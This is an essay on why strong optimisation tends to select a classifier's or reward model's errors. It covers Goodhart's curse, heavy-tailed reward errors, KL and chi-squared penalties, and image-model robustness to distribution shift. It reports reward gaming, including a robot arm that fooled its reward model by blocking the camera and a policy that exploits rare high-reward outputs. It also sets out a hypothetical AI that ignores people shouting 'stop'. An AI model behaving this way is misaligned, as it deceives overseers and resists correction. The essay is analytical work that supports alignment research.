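The essay traces the story to a question at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, and had asked whether it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Laveen Kanal and a colleague published research in 1964 on finding tanks in aerial photographs, but an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness. Kanal remembered the method working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The most likely explanation, according to the essay, is that people came to repeat Fredkin's question as fact.

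Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a better-documented case, a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions that influenced its output showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

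### Noise, ordinary mistakes and blind spots

Other cases are harder to categorise. Salvatore and colleagues began with random coloured dots and adjusted them step by step to raise the probability that a network gave to "cat". They stopped when the probability passed 90%, though the image still looked like noise to a person.

This image meets the wide definition of an adversarial example but not the narrow one, because the search did not start from a correctly labelled picture. The researchers wanted to map which images the network classifies as cats, and their search would also have stopped at a picture of a real cat.

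A mistake on an input from the training distribution seems to be the plainest case of ordinary error, but the same input can also be an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. People did much the same for fun with *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that says whether a photograph contains a hot dog, and they fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. If somebody happens to photograph a granola bar and the app gets it wrong, that is an ordinary error, but the identical photograph is an adversarial example if somebody tried a hundred snacks and kept the one that fooled the app. The difference is in how the picture was selected, which nobody can tell by inspecting it.

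A model can be fooled without anyone intending to fool it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot arm was trained by trial and error to reach a target. A reward model, a second network trained to predict human ratings, scored its attempts. The arm learned to stop between the camera and the target, where it only looked as if it had reached the target.

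Training repeats whatever scores well, so it can end up in a blind spot of the reward model without any aim to deceive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". This definition covers the arm and doesn't mention intent. The arm's behaviour is proxy failure, and its final position is also an adversarial example in the wide sense. It is not one under Gilmer and colleagues' definition, because there was no attacker, but a deliberate attack could have caused the same error in the reward model.

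### A shift that the optimiser causes

People usually think of distributional shift as a change in the world, such as a new camera or a different season. An optimiser can cause one while the world stays the same. Suppose it draws candidates from D and keeps those whose score s(x) is at least c. The inputs that it keeps follow a new distribution:

Q(x) = D(x) / P(s ≥ c) if s(x) ≥ c, and Q(x) = 0 otherwise.

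P(s ≥ c) is the share of D that reaches the threshold. The inputs the optimiser keeps all come from D, but their distribution, Q, is different. If one input in a million reaches the threshold, each of those inputs is a million times as common under Q as under D. A fault that affects one input in a million has almost no effect on test accuracy, yet it could account for every input the optimiser keeps.

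A search that follows gradients can leave D. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an example from Nikhil Mishra and colleagues (2017), who trained networks to predict what happens when a robot moves, then used an optimiser to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. With some of the networks, the optimiser chose actions because the networks wrongly predicted that objects would move without being touched or that the arm would pass through them. These plans earned much less reward in the simulator than predicted. The gap nearly closed when the researchers used their own prediction method and kept the search close to the kinds of action in the training data. This result is consistent with the search itself having moved the inputs to where the predictions were bad, although the networks weren't classifiers and the experiment changed more than one thing at once.

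This kind of shift is directed at the classifier's errors, whereas the weather changes regardless of where a tank detector is weak. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that optimising a proxy U for a goal V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". Training on the new data may fix the weather problem, but a new search can find different mistakes in the retrained classifier.

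The search leads towards error only where wrong inputs score at least as well as right ones. Elsewhere, being more selective can improve the results, which is why people sensibly trust a classifier more when its confidence is high. In the example with 1,001 numbers, every step up the scale improves the outcome except the last, so an optimiser that stopped at 999 would get the best result.

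## Why a search for high scores selects a classifier's mistakes

Whether a harder search finds better inputs or worse ones depends on which inputs get the very highest scores. The argument that they will be mistakes has four premises:

1. The classifier has some false positives.
2. Some of these score at least as high as the best true positives.
3. The search can reach them.
4. They cost no more to produce than true positives do.

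If all four hold, a strong enough search will return a false positive, provided the best false positive outscores every true positive. If the best false positive only ties with the best true positive, the search may return either, and it will usually return whichever kind is more common or easier to find.

### How well the premises hold

Most people would agree that a classifier trained on examples has false positives. But a proof checker, which goes through a formal mathematical proof line by line, accepts only valid proofs unless it has a bug. Nobody knows how to write such a checker for smiles or good plans.

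Some false positives also score as high as the best true positives. Test accuracy does not measure this, because it counts wrong labels regardless of how they rank. Two smile recognisers might each be wrong about one photograph in a million, but one might make its mistakes on doubtful cases that barely pass, while the other scores its mistakes higher than any real smile. A recogniser that relied on the curve of the mouth could easily do the latter, since a cartoonist can draw a wider grin than any human face allows. Real classifiers do make confident mistakes, such as the noise-like "cats" in Salvatore and colleagues' study.

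Whether a search can reach a false positive depends on which inputs the optimiser can produce. An optimiser that only picks photographs from a family album can't return a molecular smiley-face however long it runs, but one that sets the colour of every pixel can produce any picture. The premise that a search can reach false positives becomes more plausible as optimisers grow more powerful, however the classifier changes.

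Most optimisers also have limited time, energy or money. Forgers seldom counterfeit pennies, because a convincing copy would cost more than a penny. An optimiser with limited resources will likewise produce real smiles if they earn more points than imitations for the same resources. In Yudkowsky's example, the optimiser produces smiley-faces because they are tiny and so take few resources to make. But an optimiser with resources to spare will choose a false positive that scores strictly higher, even if it takes more resources to produce.

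### Accepting everything that passes

Suppose an optimiser draws candidates at random and accepts all those that pass a threshold. Let p be the share of candidates that are good and pass, and q the share that are bad and pass. Mistakes then make up this fraction of what it accepts:

q / (p + q)

If a grader wrongly passes one candidate in 100,000, and one in 1,000 is good and passes, mistakes make up about 1% of what the optimiser accepts. If only one in 10 million is good and passes, the same error rate means that about 99% of accepted candidates are mistakes. The same effect occurs when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

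Here a mistake only has to pass the threshold, not outscore the good candidates. A grader that made a hundredth as many mistakes would reduce the 99% to 50%. But people use powerful searches mainly to find rare things, such as a new drug or a proof mathematicians haven't found, and the rarer the target, the more accurate the grader must be. The calculation also treats p and q as fixed. A stricter threshold changes both, and it improves the results if it removes a larger share of the bad candidates than of the good ones.

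### Keeping the best of many

Now suppose that the optimiser keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, and that a share e of all candidates are errors that outscore everything else. With n independent draws, the chance that the winner is an error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate e is one in a million, 1,000 draws include at least one error 0.1% of the time. A million draws include one 63% of the time, and 10 million almost always do. If the classifier's error rate is a hundred times lower, the risk at 10 million draws falls to about 10%, but a billion draws almost always include an error. In this model, reducing the error rate a hundredfold exactly offsets a hundredfold larger search.

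The example assumes the most contentious premise, that errors outscore everything else, and shows only how soon a search will find one. Greater accuracy does solve the problem for a search of fixed size, since an error rate of one in a million is tolerable if the search never draws more than 1,000 candidates. The relationship between error rate and search size also applies only to random draws. A search that follows gradients may find an error that random sampling would almost never produce.

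### The optimiser's curse

Even small errors can affect a search. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. They proved that, on average, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate and usually less, even if the estimate for each option is right on average (unbiased).

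For the proof, let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The overestimate of a is its estimate minus its true value. Replacing a's true value with b's, which is at least as high, cannot increase this difference. Replacing a's estimate with b's, which is no higher, cannot increase it either. The result is b's estimate minus b's true value, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average overestimate of a is therefore zero or more.

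*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces some of their examples. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the excess is 1.54 standard deviations. It grows slowly after that, to about two for 30 options and a little under five for a million.

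The excess is smaller when the options really differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. Errors that all the estimates share also matter less. If a recogniser overrates every photograph by the same amount, the photographs' ranking doesn't change.

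The curse means that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated, but it is still the best bet when all the estimates are equally reliable. When some are much less reliable than others, the highest estimate can belong to a bad option. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but in about nine cases out of ten the highest one belongs to a bad action. A classifier may have a similar problem if it is reliable on ordinary inputs and erratic on strange ones.

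Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the options are. After seeing the estimates, she adjusts each one towards what she expected beforehand, adjusting unreliable estimates more. This can change which option she chooses as well as how good she expects it to be. In the example with ten actions, a sensible correction would discount an estimate of $150 so heavily that a reliable estimate of $12 would rank above it.

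But she needs to know the prior and the reliability of each estimate, and both Ben-Haim and a commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* ask where she would get them. For a classifier, she would need to know how erratic its scores are on inputs unlike any that people have checked. Arbital adds that a wide search would exploit mistakes in the prior or in the reliability figures, just as it exploits mistakes in the estimates.

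### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky claims that optimising a proxy U for a true value V selects places where U exceeds V. He called this "Goodhart's Curse", a combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. According to the "Goodhart's Curse" entry, it holds even if U is right on average in every neighbourhood. Yudkowsky expects the problem to worsen as machines get more powerful, because they will search a larger space and find smaller loopholes.

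The entry also considers a machine that learns. Its designers could tell it to treat U as its current estimate of a target T, which they hope means the same as V. As the machine learns more, U gets closer to T, so greater capability removes one source of error, but it does not bring T closer to V.

Suppose the designers define T by reference to human brains. While the machine is uncertain about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about T and acts cautiously, which protects them. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that the best outcome under the designers' definition of T is to feed everyone heroin. People shout "stop", but the machine learns nothing new about T from their shouting, so it no longer has that reason to be cautious.

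This shows that a proxy can fail, but doesn't prove that every proxy will. The optimiser's curse explains why U overstates V at the winning point, but not why V should be low there. According to the entry, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. The entry also includes Scott Garrabrant's counterexample, in which U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, so choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V.

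In the smile case, by contrast, maximising smiles would produce almost no happiness, while maximising happiness would produce more smiles than there would otherwise be, though perhaps only 10^-30 of the possible number. The entry tentatively suggests that happiness sits on one of many local peaks in the smile score, far below the highest.

### A noisy classifier and a nearly perfect one

A simple model shows what makes these cases differ. Give each candidate a true value V, let E be the classifier's error, and let the score be

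U = V + E.

Suppose V and E are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V and E contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

average V among candidates with score U = U/2.

Each extra point of score comes with half a point of true value on average, however high the score goes. Greater accuracy helps at every level of search. If the error's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its original size, true value makes up 99% of the score on average.

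A second classifier scores almost every candidate exactly right, but it overrates one in a million by 100 points, regardless of the candidate's true value. By the usual measures it is far better than the noisy classifier, because its scores have a correlation of about 0.995 with true value, against 0.71. A third classifier makes the same error only once in 100 million candidates. The table shows the average true value of the candidates each classifier accepts as the threshold rises.

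| Accepted if U is at least | Normal error as large as V | One gross error in a million | One gross error in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the threshold rises, the noisy classifier keeps improving, while the two nearly perfect ones do much better at first and then become useless. At a threshold of 4, about 32 candidates in a million pass on merit and one passes by error. At 6, only one in a billion passes on merit, but one in a million still passes by error, so almost everything that passes is an ordinary candidate with a false score. Making gross errors a hundred times rarer raises the best attainable average from about 4 to about 5, but the average still collapses at higher thresholds.

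The gross errors bring the accepted candidates back down to the average, which is 0 in this model, but not below it. Their quality would recover if the threshold rose well above 100, since no error is larger than that. However, fewer than one candidate in 10^2,000 would reach such a score on merit, so no real search would reach that threshold.

### Light and heavy tails

The general version of this contrast concerns the tail of the error, or how quickly larger and larger errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. In symbols,

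e^(tx) × P(E > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Normal errors are light-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls like 1/x³, for example.

Suppose a score is the sum of true value V and error E. A score of at least 10 can arise because V and E are both at least 5, or because V is above average and E is at least 10. If V and E are both normal with standard deviation 1, the first case is about 20 billion times as likely as the second. If V is still normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x, the second is about 200,000 times as likely as the first. A search for high scores finds the more likely combination, so it selects for true value as well as error when errors are normal, but for little besides error when they are heavy-tailed.

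In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Kwa and Thomas set out conditions under which each outcome occurs, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the proofs. They model optimisation as keeping every candidate whose score reaches a threshold t, and ask what happens to the average V as t grows without limit. If V and E are independent, the results are:

- The average V returns to its starting level if E is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), V has a finite mean, and large values of V become rare faster than equally large errors by more than a factor of t. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".
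- The average V grows without limit if V has a finite mean but no upper bound, and the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, shrinks to zero.

Even under catastrophic Goodhart, a moderate search can help, because the average true value V typically rises for a while before falling back as the search intensifies. A heavy-tailed error is harmless if V has an even heavier tail. For example, someone choosing among projects, a few of which would be enormously valuable, could trust an evaluator that makes fairly large errors, provided that huge successes are more common than huge overestimates.

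These results explain why accuracy matters a lot when errors are normally distributed but little, in the limit, when they are heavy-tailed. Shrinking normal errors makes true value a larger share of every score. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, and a better classifier makes every error a tenth as large. Errors above any given size become a thousand times rarer, which greatly improves a search of fixed size. But their chance still falls like 1/x³ as x grows, while the chance of an equally large true value falls much faster, so a strong enough search still selects candidates whose high scores come mostly from error.

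Kwa and Thomas conclude that, to the extent that their model holds, much of the problem of getting an AI to do useful safety research is finding a classifier that can judge plans with light-tailed errors. A commenter suggested averaging many independent evaluations to reduce the heavy tails. Averaging makes large errors rarer and smaller, but with any fixed number of evaluators, a tail that falls off like 1/x³ still falls off at that rate. The commenter also doubted that evaluations could be truly independent, since people who rate the same thing tend to make the same mistakes.

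### When the error depends on the true value

If V and E are independent, selecting for a high score can never make the average V lower than it would be with no selection, so the word "catastrophic" is too strong for the theorem's result. How bad the average is depends on the candidates. It is acceptable for essays by competent students but dreadful for a machine that can arrange matter at will, because a random arrangement of matter contains no people.

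Selection can do worse than chance only if the error depends on the true value, which it often does in practice. Kwa and Thomas expect ambitious plans to have larger effects and also to be harder to judge. Limited resources can also link error to true value. A commenter mentions work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which an optimiser has fixed resources and its instructions omit some things people value. Every improvement uses resources, so the optimiser sacrifices whatever the instructions omit. The commenter finds this unsurprising, and perhaps misleading, because the model excludes improvements that use no extra resources, such as deciding to sleep in a bed instead of on the floor.

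Dependence between the error and V can also defeat a classifier whose errors look harmless. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is perfectly accurate on candidates more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction. On the mediocre ones in between, it makes an unbiased, light-tailed error, which is normal with standard deviation 2. Yet the average V of the candidates it accepts falls to zero as the threshold rises. About one candidate in a billion scores at least 6 because its V is that high, while roughly one in a thousand is a mediocre candidate that reaches the same score through error.

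If the classifier made the same large errors on all candidates, the average V would keep rising by a fifth of a point for each point of score. Excellent candidates would then sometimes be overrated too, and could compete with the overrated mediocre ones. So making a classifier more accurate on only the best candidates can worsen the result of a strong search. The example is artificial, but it shows that light tails and unbiased scores are not enough.

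### Penalties for straying from ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models have a partial defence. They train a model to get high scores from a reward model, and they subtract a penalty for moving away from the behaviour of the original model. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new distribution of outputs and Q the original one, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

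If the new model produces an output much more often than the old one does, that output adds to the sum only in proportion to the logarithm of the increase.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty cannot rule out catastrophic Goodhart when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence. It behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous score.

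Suppose that under the original model the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A new model could produce rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs, instead of once in 10¹⁸. This would raise the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.0003. If the original rewards were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. If the true value of the outputs is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the divergence is as small as 0.0003, so almost all of the gain in the heavy-tailed example is error.

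The proof applies when each action always has the same result and the reward depends only on the finished output, as when a language model writes text. It does not require the error to be independent of the true value. But it shows only that such behaviour exists, not that training will find it. The authors think training would more likely increase both reward and distance, which could still produce real value. They also prove that the true value grows without limit as developers reduce the penalty's weight, if rewards are light-tailed, errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound.

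They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models use, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. Because samples rarely include extreme values, they also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences with high rewards. The search found no sequence worth exploiting in the way their theorem describes, since using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of about 13.

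This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two small models, but not a strong guarantee, because there are more than 10^2,000 possible sequences and a better search might find ones that score higher. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value should keep rising, yet other researchers have seen it fall when they trained hard against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in reward models depend on the true value.

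### A guarantee for limited search

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a result that holds even with both heavy tails and dependence. It limits how far the optimiser may move from a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy qualifies if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount.

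They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average, over the new behaviour, of how many times more common each situation and action has become, minus 1. If gains count in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ).

The square-root term is the most that error can contribute to the proxy gain. The proxy is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour can raise the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation times the square root of χ². Subtracting that limit from the proxy gain gives the smallest gain that must come from the part that follows the true reward.

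For an optimiser that keeps the best-scoring share s of candidates, χ² is 1/s − 1. The classifier in the earlier table with one gross error in a million has an r of about 0.995. If the optimiser keeps the best candidate in 1,000, the formula guarantees a real gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. At one in 10,000, it no longer guarantees any gain. The actual average value peaks when the optimiser keeps around one in 50,000 and is close to zero by one in a million, so the bound is cautious here but roughly indicates when harder selection becomes a problem. Since χ² grows roughly in proportion to 1/s, selecting 100 times as hard for the same penalty requires cutting 1 − r² to about a hundredth of its value.

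Chi-squared also detects the exploit that the KL penalty misses. The model whose outputs earned enormous rewards once in 100,000 times has a KL divergence of only 0.0003, but its χ² is about 100 million because it made those high-reward outputs 10 trillion times as common.

Several simulations tested penalties of this type. In one, an optimiser controlled some of the cars on a road and received rewards for high average speed. With no penalty, its cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Its true score, based on commuting time, was −57.4, against −2.3 for the base policy (closer to zero is better). With a χ² penalty on situations and actions, it scored −1.2, close to the −0.9 achieved by training directly on commuting time. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because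 it uses the best-performing penalty strength, which would be harder for a designer to choose without measuring the true reward.

A penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. A program that gave diabetic patients insulin could keep every dose close to the base policy's and still, over time, move their glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the program's doses did not improve on the base policy, but penalties on the glucose levels that patients reached did.

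To set the penalty from the bound's formula, designers need to know r, the correlation between the proxy and a true reward that they may be unable to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases in which a better policy exists but the formula never guarantees an improvement. The bound also covers only policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does, so it offers no guarantee when every improvement requires something new.

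## How capable classifiers do when the data change without an adversary

Many of the changes in data between a classifier's training and its use are unrelated to its mistakes. For example, hospitals buy new scanners and photographers work in fog, but nobody selects the resulting images for the scores the classifier gives them. Greater capability is most likely to protect classifiers against this kind of change, and on the whole it does.

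Most research on the question uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers test classifiers on other pictures of the same classes. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression to the original test photographs at five levels of severity.

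### Accuracy and effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine two classifiers. One is right about 80% of ordinary test pictures and 75% of shifted ones, and the other about 90% and 76%. The second does slightly better after the shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses only five. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plot the results of many standard models and fit a curve, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a classifier f achieves beyond that:

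ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift. The curve becomes a straight line if accuracies are written as log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)).

Suppose a shift halves the odds of a right answer for every standard model. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. One with 90% should fall to 82%. The first classifier in the example therefore does eight points better than predicted, while the second does six points worse. A standard model with 95% ordinary accuracy should fall only to about 90.5%, even though its effective robustness is zero, because high accuracy alone reduces the loss.

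Not all papers define "effective robustness" this way. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on ordinary data, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and every standard model did worse on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets. Most techniques intended to make models robust did not raise accuracy under natural shifts above what ordinary accuracy predicted, and success on artificially altered images was at best a weak predictor of success on natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which put a few models one or two points above their predicted accuracy, but not reliably. Of two models trained on the same 300 million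 Google images, one was 1.1 points above its prediction and the other was 0.2 below.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. In one task, they trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, scoring each model only on the region of the world where it did worst. A straight line still accounted for 98% of the variation in shifted accuracy (after a transformation much like log-odds). In the paper's main tests, old methods, such as matching each image to its nearest neighbour in the training data, fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

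These results partly support Hibbard's side of the dispute. Researchers who improved ordinary accuracy usually improved accuracy on new data as well, without having to foresee how the data would change. But the improvement was no larger than the line predicted, and a gap remained.

### CLIP and the choice of baseline

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line. It learned from 400 million images to match pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. One version correctly classified 63% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 42% of the sketches. Even a model trained on ImageNet that classified 68% of the ordinary pictures correctly would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right.

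Part of CLIP's lead in effective robustness comes from the way researchers measured it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC. A model does worse on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, so its predicted accuracy on shifted data is lower and easier to exceed. When Shi and colleagues based the prediction on both ordinary tests, CLIP's advantage diminished.

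This correction matters more for explaining CLIP than for using it. CLIP is still far better at sorting drawings than a typical ImageNet model.

### Whether CLIP had already seen the sketches

A simpler explanation for CLIP's success is that the web is full of drawings, so CLIP has already trained on the kinds of images that are a shift for an ImageNet model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those without similar counterparts.

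They then took out every LAION image that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet image did, and trained CLIP again from scratch. This removed about 12 million of 201 million images. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP classified correctly.

| Test set | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
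| ObjectNet | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2 | 44.1 |

Accuracy fell by five or six points on renditions and sketches and hardly changed elsewhere. Accuracy on sketches was still about 30 points above what an ImageNet model would achieve, so close copies explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

But the retrained model had still seen plenty of other drawings. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a program to separate photographs from renditions, and found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection, about 12 million images, were renditions. They then filtered out renditions to build a set of 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on this set did markedly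 worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

"Illusion" seems too strong a word when the two experiments are considered together. If a model has seen photographs of dogs and drawings of cats, and can then recognise a drawing of a dog, it has learned something general about drawings. (The earlier paper leaves open whether CLIP works this way.) But the follow-up does undermine the idea that a classifier could learn to recognise drawings from photographs alone, given enough of them.

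### Distortions that the web does not contain

ImageNet-C's distortions are no longer new to today's models, because the web images they train on already include plenty of blur and compression. For a fairer test, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six highly artificial distortions in *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, another covers it with stickers made from unrelated images, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. They compared 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 19 people in a laboratory on sorting the pictures into 16 broad classes.

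The distortions cut one large CLIP-based model's accuracy from 99.8% on undistorted pictures to 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on pictures with stickers. After training on the distortions, it reached 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify many more of them. Despite drops like these, the best model roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. People beat every model only on the most severe vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models in similar experiments.

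This is the best evidence for the optimistic side, because the models had probably never seen anything like these pictures. The comparison favours the models a little, since the participants saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between their errors scored between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think models use many cues at once, probably including the background.

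Newer work finds weaknesses under much milder changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes in brightness, to the inputs of six large models from OpenAI and Meta, and judged the models generally not robust. They measured how far each edit moved a model's internal description of a picture. Such a shift need not change the label, but they found that classification accuracy fell too. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews tests of models that handle both images and text, and likewise concludes that their performance can be fragile when inputs are altered.

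A network's design also affects how well it handles changes in the data. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares a standard network with one designed to account for quarter-turn rotations. The second network scored about 15 points higher when tested on a different collection of pet photographs, with different cameras and locations. On tissue slides from other hospitals, it scored about two points higher overall and did better on nine slides out of ten.

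### A fit to 36 models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), puts a number on the benefit of scale. They tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their measure is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after a change to the picture, averaged over six categories of change. A straight line through the results gives

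failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

The line predicts a failure rate of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion, a drop of about 13 points. A separate fit for training data gives a drop of only 3.2 points for ten times as many images. Larger models tend to be trained on more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the drops were 12.5 points for parameters and less than half a point for data.

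The study calls the changes "attacks", but nobody optimised any of them against the model under test:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, each laid over every picture in the same way;
- objects cut out and placed on plain or noisy backgrounds;
- the standard corruptions of ImageNet-C;
- the paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet-R.

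Despite its title, the study by Zimmerli and colleagues has a main result about distributional shift. They did not use a model's answers to adjust pictures so that the model would do worse, and they leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

Read that way, the result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that adding parameters to a given model would reduce its failures by 13 points, because the models differ in much besides size. The best of them, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time after training on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many images only came close to matching it. The line also can't continue indefinitely, since beyond about 35 billion parameters it would predict a negative failure rate.

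People still did better than models in a small comparison within the study. Six participants sorted pictures into ten classes under one of the harshest masks and stayed above 93% accuracy, while the best of five models reached about 87%. This appears to conflict with the *LAION-C* result, but none of the five was among the study's largest models, and the participants could look at the pictures for as long as they liked.

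One of those five was an older network that Zimmerli and colleagues had trained further on masked pictures, which raised its accuracy under the harsh mask from 26% to 87%. Networks trained this way did well on masks with new shapes, densities and rotations, but much less well with new colours.

### When better ordinary accuracy does not help

The straight line has exceptions, some of them in uses where mistakes matter. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were all about 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. The new hospital could hardly have predicted from the ordinary test scores which models would work well there.

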